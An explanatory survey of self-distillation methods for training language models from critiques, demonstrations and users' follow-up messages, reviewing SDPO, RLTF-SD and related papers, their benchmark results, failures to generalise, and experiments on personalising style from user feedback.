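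The self-teacher changes between updates because it shares the weights being trained. When it always used the student's current weights, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a set of programming problems was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with the self-teacher frozen at its starting weights, and 49.3% when it used a slow-moving average of the student's weights.

### Learning from a revised answer

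A developer could instead ask the model for a new answer and train on that. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, do this in a method they call RLTF-SD. The model answers, a much larger model criticises the answer, and the first model revises it. Training then makes the revised answer more or less likely as a response to the original question, with no critique in the prompt. The weight on each revision is

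its reward − the average reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and all four revisions are correct. GRPO's usual baseline, the revisions' average reward, would give every revision a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from a critique that always worked. Using the first attempts' average reward as the baseline instead gives each revision a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

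Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, then tested its first answers without any critique. The model solved 80% of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, compared with 37% after GRPO and 6% before training. On MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the gain over GRPO was much smaller, at 54.8% compared with 52.6%. Replacing the critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered.

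Self-distillation also raised the average score on LitBench, a creative writing benchmark for stories, from 4.2 to 8.8 out of 10, while GRPO reached 6.8. But language models supplied both the critiques and the scores, so this mostly shows that a model can learn to write stories that another model scores highly.

Unlike SDPO, RLTF-SD has a reward that can override the critique, which matters when the feedback is an opinion. If a bad suggestion makes an answer worse than the average first attempt, the revision gets a negative weight and training discourages it. SDPO's formula has no reward, so the student moves towards whatever the feedback made more likely.

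SDPO corrects the student's own answer, which seems to help. Hübotter and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning the student on successful answers written by the self-teacher. On the same programming problems, fine-tuning reached 42.7%, against 48.8% for SDPO, and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

### Learning from a demonstration

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same procedure, but with an expert's answer in place of a comment. The student sees only the question, while the self-teacher also sees the expert's answer. They ask the self-teacher to respond in its own way to discourage it from copying the expert.

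Shenfeld and colleagues' justification starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes each new probability proportional to the old one times e^(reward / β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant, so anyone who knew the best policy could work out the reward. Nobody knows it, but they assume that the model with a demonstration in its prompt comes close, which they call the In-Context Assumption. Substituting this model, the self-teacher, for the best policy turns the reward into the log of the self-teacher's probability over the student's, which is SDPO's advantage added up over the answer.

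The researchers checked the assumption on a task in which a model must choose the right software tool and call it correctly. The model succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the demonstration. The perfect score is not strong evidence, because the demonstration was an expert's answer to the same question. The researchers also read 50 of the self-teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid, which is better evidence. The self-teacher stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

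Staying close should help a model keep its old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once training on the next began. The choice of method may matter less for learning a single task, where a theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between the two.

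### Results on tasks with a right answer

SDPO's best-known result comes from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. The feedback was the kind a programmer gets from a practice website, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

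Hübotter and colleagues also trained two models on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. For a failed attempt, they gave the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question instead of a comment. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. SDPO was far ahead in chemistry, but GRPO did better in biology with both models.

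Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses text and judges each token separately. To isolate the effects of these two differences, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO, and the full version did better still, so both differences helped.

On the programming problems, the self-teacher often had more than an error message to go on. If another attempt at the problem had passed the tests, its prompt included that solution. The researchers tested the ingredients separately, over 60 training steps:

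| What the self-teacher sees | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A solution that passed | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

With the error messages alone, the student performed about as well as GRPO. The best result also required solutions that had passed the tests, but a complaint about a condolence letter doesn't come with another letter known to be right.

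Feedback alone did help with some very hard problems. The researchers trained the model repeatedly on a single problem that it could almost never solve, using the error messages from each round of attempts. Across nine such problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in one long conversation. Before this training, the self-teacher's success rate was zero on 15 of the full set of 19 hard problems, so its probabilities can guide the student even when the self-teacher can't solve the problem. The average reduction in attempts was modest, from about 2,180 per problem with plain sampling to about 1,740 with SDPO.

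SDPO also depends on how well a model uses text in its prompt, which generally improves with model size. Among Qwen3 models, SDPO outperformed GRPO slightly with the smallest models and by more with larger ones. With an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of advantage, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

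### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

The LiveCodeBench result has a weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back half of each problem's test cases but none of the problems. In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half the problems reserved for testing. After 200 training steps, accuracy on the reserved problems had changed by this many percentage points:

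| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

They did reproduce SDPO's early lead on the problems used in training. Its solutions to those problems also passed most of the test cases it had not seen, so the model had learned to solve the problems, not just to pass particular tests. But that skill did not transfer to new problems. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen models, whereas the original comparison had stopped at about 80. GRPO improved on new problems after training on the same half of the 131 problems, so the small amount of training data alone does not seem to explain SDPO's overfitting.

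The science results have a similar limit. Averaged over the four sciences and tool use, SDPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the subject they were trained on, at 66.1% and 67.0%. Training on one science with SDPO lowered accuracy in the other subjects by an average of 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

If the In-Context Assumption held, moving the model towards the self-teacher should also increase reward. To test this, Adhinarta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and the update that would most increase reward on the reserved programming problems. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's values were slightly positive but lower than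 GRPO's. SDPO's updates were also almost identical from run to run, whereas GRPO's varied a great deal. Averaging over more data removes random variation, but it can't correct a consistent error in direction.

For mathematics, they studied a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), whose self-teacher sees a worked solution. In one test, the solutions evidently made no difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% after training with the correct solutions, 65.1% with solutions to unrelated problems, and 65.3% with no solutions. The student gained more when it had to answer without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length first, while the self-teacher used that mode. The student had learned to reason at length. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), published a month later, also found that the largest gains recurred when the self-teacher saw only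 the problem.

Another independent comparison was less damaging for SDPO. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks. SDPO raised the average score from 30.2% to 38.8%, while GRPO, which used a plain right-or-wrong reward, raised it to 39.6%. SDPO can therefore improve a model on questions it wasn't trained on, but it had no advantage over GRPO in this test.

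### When knowing the answer removes useful doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that short answers like SDPO's, which looked like a benefit in chemistry, can be a sign of damage in mathematics. A model working through a hard problem often writes "wait" or "maybe", then goes back and tries something else, but it has no reason to do this when it can see the solution. On 100 problems, one reasoning model averaged 183 such words per answer without help and 9 with the full solution in its prompt.

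The self-teacher therefore gives "wait" a low probability, and the student learns to avoid it. But the student can't see the solution, so when it avoids "wait" it loses a chance to catch its mistakes. Kim and colleagues first showed the effect by ordinary fine-tuning on 800 correct answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on correct answers it had written without help, and to 20.2% after training on correct answers it had written with the solution in view.

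SDPO with full solutions lowered the same model's AIME score by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the self-teacher was given the final write-up without the reasoning behind it. Kim and colleagues conclude that confident, compressed reasoning works on narrow, familiar tasks but does harm on varied or new ones.

This problem may be milder for ordinary comments, since "shorter, please" reveals much less than a worked solution. But a comment can still give the self-teacher information that the student lacks. If a user mentions halfway through a conversation that they are a doctor, a self-teacher with this information will favour technical language from the first sentence, whereas the student might sensibly have asked who the answer was for.

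Several teams have tried to keep the detailed signal while limiting the damage, mostly by bringing the right-or-wrong check back:

- Li and colleagues use comments only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The model tries again with the comment, and the weights change only if a verifier confirms that some of the new attempts are correct. Their average was 46.3%.
- *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) uses the gap between student and self-teacher only to decide how much weight each token gets. Its self-teacher sees only the model's own verified answers.
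- *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) trains the self-teacher as well as the student, and did better than pure distillation when it added rewards for correct results.

Using the self-teacher selectively may also help. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the self-teacher's guidance pointed reliably towards success when the student's answer was failing, but was noisy when the student was already on a correct path. To apply this finding, though, a developer has to know which answers are failing.

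### Is the model with the comment a better judge?

These methods all assume that the model judges an answer better with the extra information than without it. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) states the underlying idea as a hypothesis that evaluation is easier than generation. SDPO specifically requires the comment to improve the probabilities of individual tokens in an answer the model has already written.

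For code, a developer can test part of this before training by running tests on the self-teacher's own programs to see whether the extra information improves them. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model solved 27.9% of the problems alone, 32.5% with error messages, and 42.5% with error messages and a passing solution.

However, better programs do not guarantee better judgements of each token. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports that worked solutions made self-teachers better at solving problems and recovering from errors, but not reliably better at recognising errors or guiding the student token by token. Adhinarta and colleagues' similarity scores suggest the same. With code, at least, testing the trained model on new problems reveals these failures.

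No such test exists for a letter of condolence. After a complaint that the letter is cold, the self-teacher will assign higher probabilities to warmer phrases. This shows that the comment had an effect, but not that the new letter is better. A developer could ask people or an LLM judge to compare the letters, but their judgments would also be opinions. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO only on tasks with checkable answers. They warn that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback, and call SDPO's value for open-ended writing "an open empirical question".

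Even in the paper's small example, the user's comment changed the request. The user had asked for all numbers from 1 to n, and most readers would say that the first function was correct. The user then said, "Don't include n." But SDPO trains the student on the original question, so the model becomes more likely to leave out n when the next person asks for the numbers from 1 to n. A unit test can check whether n is in the list, but only after somebody has decided whether it should be.

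## Does self-distillation work when the comment expresses a preference?

In March 2026, two months after SDPO appeared, several of the same researchers tried it on ordinary conversation in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026). They trained some models on old chat logs, using what real users had written next, and others on the replies of simulated users who each wanted a particular style. Training on the logs mostly produced small gains on general benchmarks, while the simulated users got the style they wanted within a few dozen exchanges. Two later teams also got good results with simulated users. But there seems to be no published trial in which a model learned by self-distillation from real people's comments on its answers and the same people judged the result.

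### From a chat log to training examples

The method splits each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the history up to and including the user's latest request, y is the model's answer, and o is the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a letter of condolence, then replies "warmer, please" to the first draft and "shorter, please" to the second. The first triple contains the original request, the first letter and "warmer, please". The second contains everything up to and including "warmer, please", the second letter and "shorter, please". The method doesn't use the third letter because no message follows it.

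SDPO then works as it does with an error message, except that the self-teacher's prompt contains o and describes it as a future user message to use as a guide. Nobody has to label o as praise, a complaint or a new request, a step that was a weak point of earlier methods. If o is unrelated to the answer, the self-teacher's probabilities should hardly differ from the student's, and the model should learn almost nothing from it.

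To keep things simple, Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate an advantage only for the token that appears in the answer, not for the 20 or 100 most likely alternatives. A better token that isn't in the answer therefore gets no advantage, and becomes more likely only as training makes competing tokens less likely.

Chat logs also create a problem that live conversations don't, because SDPO is meant to correct the student's own answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged ones. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo opened 40% of its answers with an apology and the student does so in only 2%. Apologies would then be twenty times as common in the log as in the student's own answers, and much of the training would go toward correcting a fault the student rarely has. The standard correction multiplies each example's weight by the student's probability of writing the answer divided by the original model's,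 which for these apologies is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. The logs do not record the original models' probabilities, so the researchers left the correction out and acknowledge that this biases the objective. They tried estimating the missing probabilities with a model fine-tuned to imitate the logged answers, but it made no meaningful difference.

Using one token per position can add a second bias. This shortcut gives the right update on average if the student draws the token from its own probabilities, but not if the token comes from the log.

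### Does the method maximise what the user wants?

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. Suppose the user has a hidden reward r(x, y) for each answer, which nobody can observe. Proposition 3.1 states that, under idealised assumptions,

log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The left side is SDPO's advantage for the whole answer, and Z is a normalising term. The appendix derives this as an average over the replies the user might send, from three assumptions:

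1. The user tends to choose the reply that brings the most reward: p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · e^r(x, y, o) / Z(x, y). Here p(o | x) is how likely the reply is before taking the answer into account, and r(x, y, o) is the reward for sending o after y.
2. The reward for an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies that the user would send to it.
3. A model that sees the reply updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule: π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) · p(o | x, y) / p(o | x).

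By Bayes' rule, the advantage equals log [ p(o | x, y) / p(o | x) ]. Substituting the formula for the user's behaviour gives r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y), and averaging this over replies gives the proposition.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this model "highly stylized" and offer it as intuition. But even if every assumption held, a better answer might not get a higher advantage. In ordinary RLHF, the normalising term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. Here it depends on the answer. If one answer is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever the user writes next, then log Z is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, and both have an average advantage of 0.

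Under these assumptions, the average advantage is the KL divergence between the distribution of user replies to this answer and the distribution of replies expected without knowing the answer. It measures how much the answer affects what the user writes. An answer that reliably leads to a complaint can therefore score as high as one that reliably leads to thanks.

The assumption about Bayes' rule is also a poor description of the self-teacher. People write "too long" mostly after long answers, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on that message should make long answers more probable. The real self-teacher favours shorter answers because its prompt presents the message as guidance. The method is useful because of this behaviour, which the proposition doesn't describe, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

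### Results from real chat logs

For the experiments with real users, the researchers used WildFeedback, the subset of WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples.

They tested each model before and after training on four benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard v2 use a language model to compare the answers with those of a reference model, and the score is the win rate. AlpacaEval adjusts this rate for answer length. Arena-Hard has one section of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and code, and another for creative writing. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. MMLU-Pro uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge and reasoning.

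| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
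| Olmo3-7B after SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on everything, and the two Olmo3 models improved a little. The largest gain by far was Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but that model lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. The researchers tried four learning rates on Qwen3-4B before fixing one for all the models, so tuning may account for some of its lead.

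The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and many of the changes are small. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points means it got about six more right. The AlpacaEval and IFEval scores rose in every row, which is more convincing.

The second row of the table shows the results when the researchers replaced WildFeedback with 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The gain on AlpacaEval fell by about half, the gain in creative writing nearly vanished, and the score on hard prompts dropped slightly below its starting point. Kleine Buening and colleagues are right that the method tolerates noisy data, and it can run without a feedback detector. But the better results depended on using GPT-4 to filter for conversations that contained feedback.

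They also checked whether the gains came from imitating the logged answers. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, IFEval from 81.9 to 73.2, and MMLU-Pro from 58.1 to 51.2, which rules out imitation as the source of the gains. However, this is a weak baseline, and the drop is not surprising, since some of the answers came from a weaker model and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

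A more informative test would give the self-teacher a next message from someone else's conversation. In Adhinarta and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a self-teacher with solutions to unrelated problems helped as much as one with the correct solutions. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not report training on mismatched messages, but they show that an unrelated message barely changes the self-teacher's probabilities in a set of examples. This suggests that mismatched messages would teach the model little. The gains therefore probably came from the content of users' replies, but a direct test would be better evidence.

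These results bear on the dispute over whether training on users' replies helps with new requests. Training helped Qwen3-4B more on AlpacaEval than on hard prompts, which resembles the difference Liu and colleagues had found between short questions and longer, realistic ones, but Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's reply, which larger models do better. The newer study shows that a loss on hard requests is avoidable, but it doesn't overturn the older one, because the two used different models, training methods and benchmarks.

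The benchmarks are less informative about preferences. Some users in the logs wanted shorter answers and others wanted more detail. When a benchmark uses one judge and one standard, answers in the style that judge favors score higher, so the score does not measure whether either group became happier with the answers.

### Learning one user's taste

The personalisation experiments test preferences more directly. In the first, Qwen3-4B summarised posts from a standard summarisation dataset, while Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The simulated user wrote a brief reply to each summary, and Qwen3-4B learned from it. At intervals, Qwen3-8B compared the trained model's summaries of 256 new posts with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders.

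The trained model won more than 85% of these comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so the model had been updated only about three times after the first 50. It also matched, and sometimes outperformed, the original model given the user's profile in its prompt.

In another run, the simulated user switched after 250 interactions to wanting detailed, professional writing. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This matters for a model that keeps learning from the same person, because an early comment shouldn't permanently determine how it writes.

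The last experiment trained Qwen3-8B on three users' preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions per user on varied requests. The first user disliked emojis, the second disliked filler praise, and the third disliked long lists and heavy formatting. The model kept earlier preferences while learning later ones. However, these three are easy to combine, since each asks the model to leave something out. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tests SDPO on continual training more generally, with less encouraging results. SDPO sped up learning on the current task but did not prevent forgetting, and performance sometimes collapsed on unfamiliar material.

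In the interview *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training* (Deep Learning with Yacine, April 2026), two of the paper's co-authors, Hübotter and Shenfeld, responded to a viewer who had asked whether anyone had tried the method with more subjective feedback that the model has to interpret. One of them cited the personalisation experiments, in which the model learned that a user disliked emojis or flattery, or wanted short answers. The other suggested letting the self-teacher reason about an unclear comment before assessing the answer. They had not had time to try this, but he was "sure it will work".

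They also described a limitation. Each training update moves the weights only slightly, whereas a single sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour at once. One of them hopes for a method that needs each comment only once.

Their answer about subjective feedback thus depends on simulated users, who were unusually easy to learn from. These users were instructed to judge the answer only against their profile, reply very briefly and leave out anything unrelated, so nearly every message was clear feedback about the same few qualities. In WildChat, by contrast, Naous and colleagues counted criticism or praise in only about 15% of follow-up messages. At that rate, a real user would send about 330 follow-ups before the model received 50 comments, and some of those comments would concern facts or the particular task.

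The judging was also generous. In each experiment, the judge was the same model as the simulated user and had the same profile. It was told to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and to ignore factual correctness, so a short, casual summary that missed the point of the post could beat a longer, correct one. For the last experiment, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge because they had found Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B too unreliable.

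The experiments show that self-distillation can quickly turn plain, consistent comments into a lasting style. But each of these profiles fits in a sentence or two, which a user could put in the prompt. Learning from replies would be more valuable for tastes that people show in their reactions but could not describe beforehand, and the experiments did not include any such tastes.

### Do other teams get the same result?

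The closest thing to a replication is in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* by Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026). They used plain self-distillation from the user's next message as a baseline for their own method, with different models and a different judge from those Kleine Buening and colleagues had used. On prompts from HelpSteer2, the baseline won 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, averaged over the first 250 interactions. The win rate was lower, at 57% to 70%, in another test where users mentioned facts and preferences about themselves across several conversations.

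In their third test, the model saw which flights a user had chosen in earlier rounds and had to predict the final choice, so the score did not depend on a judge's taste. Untrained models were right 40% to 42% of the time, and self-distillation raised this to between 62% and 74%. This is better evidence that the method can learn preferences from behaviour than the writing profiles were, because the user had not explained these preferences in words. However, preferences about price and flight time are much simpler than those about the tone of a condolence letter.

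In the experiment with writing preferences, plain self-distillation sometimes got worse in later interactions as the conversation history grew. Hwang and colleagues therefore had the model write guesses about what the user wanted, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as evidence accumulated. Both the student and the self-teacher received these notes, so the student had more of the information needed to imitate the self-teacher. Training with the notes beat plain self-distillation in eight of nine comparisons, mostly by a few points. Without training, putting such notes in the prompt raised accuracy on flights to only 42–48%.

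In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments on particular answers add anything once the self-teacher knows the user's general preference, a comparison the original study lacked. They trained small add-on sets of weights for four styles: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. In one version, the self-teacher received only a description of the target style. In the other, it also received a language model's critique of the student's answer. A separate model judged the results, and the version trained with critiques had a win rate of 59.6%, counting ties as half a win.

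They repeated the comparison with a tutor that learned either to explain directly or to ask guiding questions. The comment was the simulated student's next reply, much as in a real conversation, and the win rate was 56.2%. So the content of comments helps, but knowing the preference seems to account for much of the improvement.

Shen and colleagues also found that it helps to skip the update when the critic judged that an answer needed no change. For the four writing styles, this version had a 61% win rate against one that updated on every answer. It also helped the tutor that asked questions, but made little difference for the tutor that explained directly. Plain SDPO has no such check, so it can change the model even when a user replies "thanks, that's perfect".

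Some styles were harder to learn than others. The critic soon approved of most answers from the warm and impersonal versions. The concise version improved more slowly, and the thorough one ended with the lowest approval. The researchers suggest that a model can often change its tone through individual word choices, whereas changing the depth of an answer means selecting what to include.

Language models again supplied the comments and the verdicts. Three human annotators checked whether a sample of replies from the simulated students matched the preferences assigned to them, and the researchers used the results to choose the simulator's prompt.

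### What happens with real people?

Software for training on real users' comments already exists. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent during use on the user's repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. But the most informative trial with real people tested a different method, which personalises a model using ratings.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used ratings of chatbot answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given in 2023. They fine-tuned two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one with DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a short numerical code for each person, which was placed before that person's prompts. In 2025, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and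 to one with a description of them in its prompt.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of the improvement came from length, because the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers and participants tended to choose longer ones. The personalised model kept a clear advantage over the original model after the researchers adjusted for length.

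These figures are not directly comparable with the 95% win rate for self-distillation. The ratings were two years old, and a rating carries less information than a comment. The comparison was also harder, because the pooled model already reflected the tastes that most participants shared, whereas the model used for comparison in the simulated-user test had learned no preferences. Still, this trial gives little support for expecting personalisation to please real users nearly every time.

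Kirk and colleagues then reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details and written description of their values and preferences. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, but were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it read the participant's actual conversations, this rose to 40%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so people's inconsistency explains some, but not most, of the shortfall.

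GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may imitate people better. In conversation, the simulated users were also more polished than real users, agreed with the chatbot more and volunteered more about themselves. A method that learns from the next message would therefore get different material from simulated users than from real ones, who tend to write short, untidy messages.

In the self-distillation experiments, a written profile fully defined the simulated user's preference, so a model that matched the profile succeeded by definition. The simulated user did not represent any particular person. A grieving person who asks for a warmer letter has no such profile. They may find the warmer version too sentimental, and the model learns this only if they write back.

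## Which parts of an answer does a comment end up changing?

The comment "Don't include n" specifies almost exactly which characters of a program to change, but "This feels cold" doesn't specify which words of a letter to change. The self-teacher still assigns a probability to every token of the letter, so every token gets an advantage and training acts on all of them. Some of the resulting changes address the complaint, while others happen only because having a complaint in its prompt makes a model write slightly differently throughout.

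### One cold letter

Suppose a manager asks for a note to a colleague's widow, and the model writes: "Dear Mrs Hale, I am writing to express my condolences. Tom was a reliable colleague. The memorial is on Friday at 2." The manager replies, "This feels cold." With that reply in its prompt, the self-teacher might favour these changes (the example is invented):

| In the draft | Favoured after the comment | Does the manager want it? |
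|---|---|---|
| "I am writing to express my condolences" | "I am so sorry about Tom" | Yes |
| "a reliable colleague" | "a dear friend" | No, they knew each other only at work |
| "Mrs Hale" | "Ellen" | Only if they are on first-name terms |
| "The memorial is" | "Please know that the memorial is" | No, this is padding |
| "on Friday at 2" | No change | Yes, the facts should stay |

The training software uses only the advantages, not what the manager wants, and small advantages add up. Suppose the note has 30 tokens. Four of them make it cold and have advantages of −0.6, while the other 26 have advantages that average 0.1 in size. In size, the four add up to 2.4 and the rest to 2.6, so more than half of the total training signal falls on words the manager didn't object to.

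The self-teacher also scores each token given the draft up to that point. After "I am writing to express my", almost any writer would continue with "condolences", so that word gets an advantage near zero, however stiff it sounds. The negative advantage falls on an earlier token, where a warmer sentence could have started. Omissions are even harder to penalise. If the note is cold because it contains no memory of Tom, the penalty can only fall at the start of a sentence that could have described one.

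With some comments, the training signal does fall on the relevant words. Kleine Buening and colleagues mapped the advantages for an email where the user had asked for "a formal, professional tone", and the words with large negative values included "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". But the user had specified what to aim for, and informal words are easy to spot. The map is also one of a set of illustrations, which show the strongest effects clearly but don't measure the combined size of the weak ones.

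### How much of the signal is about style?

Researchers have measured the spillover mostly in mathematics and science, where they can separate the substance of an answer from its phrasing. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher a correct solution and compared two groups of tokens in the student's answers. The average magnitude of the advantage was 0.083 for numbers, operators and mathematical symbols, and about three times as large, 0.263, for formatting and connecting words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The self-teacher favored shorter and more assertive phrasing, whether or not it was related to correctness.

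Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, located the first sentence with an error in each wrong answer. On all three science benchmarks they examined, SDPO's training signal was stronger on the valid reasoning before that sentence than on the sentence itself.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. When the model's answer was wrong, a small fraction of tokens accounted for most of the divergence. This may be because the only extra information given to the model in the teaching role was whether the answer was right, so it had no other solution whose wording it could favor. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, argues that extra information becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By that standard, the comment "this feels cold" is fairly safe because it contains no other version of the letter to imitate,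 though it also gives much less information about what to fix.

Keeping only the largest disagreements between student and self-teacher may not select the tokens where the self-teacher is most reliable. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) tested related ideas on mathematics with Qwen3-4B and found that the size of a disagreement was a weak guide to whether the self-teacher could be trusted there. A token's position in the answer was a better guide, and earlier tokens were more reliable.

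Pan and colleagues try to subtract the style instead. They show the self-teacher a correct solution in one prompt and an incorrect one in another, labelling both as correct, and use the difference:

contrast = log π(token | correct solution) − log π(token | incorrect solution)

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far. Any shift caused only by having a solution in the prompt appears in both terms and cancels. The contrast can change the size of GRPO's advantage for each token but not its sign. The method outperformed GRPO and SDPO on mathematics and logic.

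A developer could try something similar with comments by subtracting the effect of an unrelated complaint, such as "the layout is confusing". This might remove the apologetic padding that any complaint produces, but it would not remove "a dear friend", which comes from the complaint about coldness. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) uses a different baseline, pairing the same feedback with unrelated prompts and subtracting its effect there. That makes sense for a programming error, but for a complaint about tone it could subtract the added warmth, which the user may want in every letter.

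### How two companies choose the place

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method that puts the comment next to the fault. An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end says little about any one of them. Cursor therefore adds a second signal:

1. Choose a message in which the model could have done better.
2. Write a short hint describing the improvement, and insert it into the context at that point.
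3. Use the model with the hint as the self-teacher, and move the student towards it for that message only.
4. Continue ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole session.

In Cursor's example, Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. The hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. It lowers the probability of the wrong tool and raises the probability of a valid one. This update doesn't include the rest of the session.

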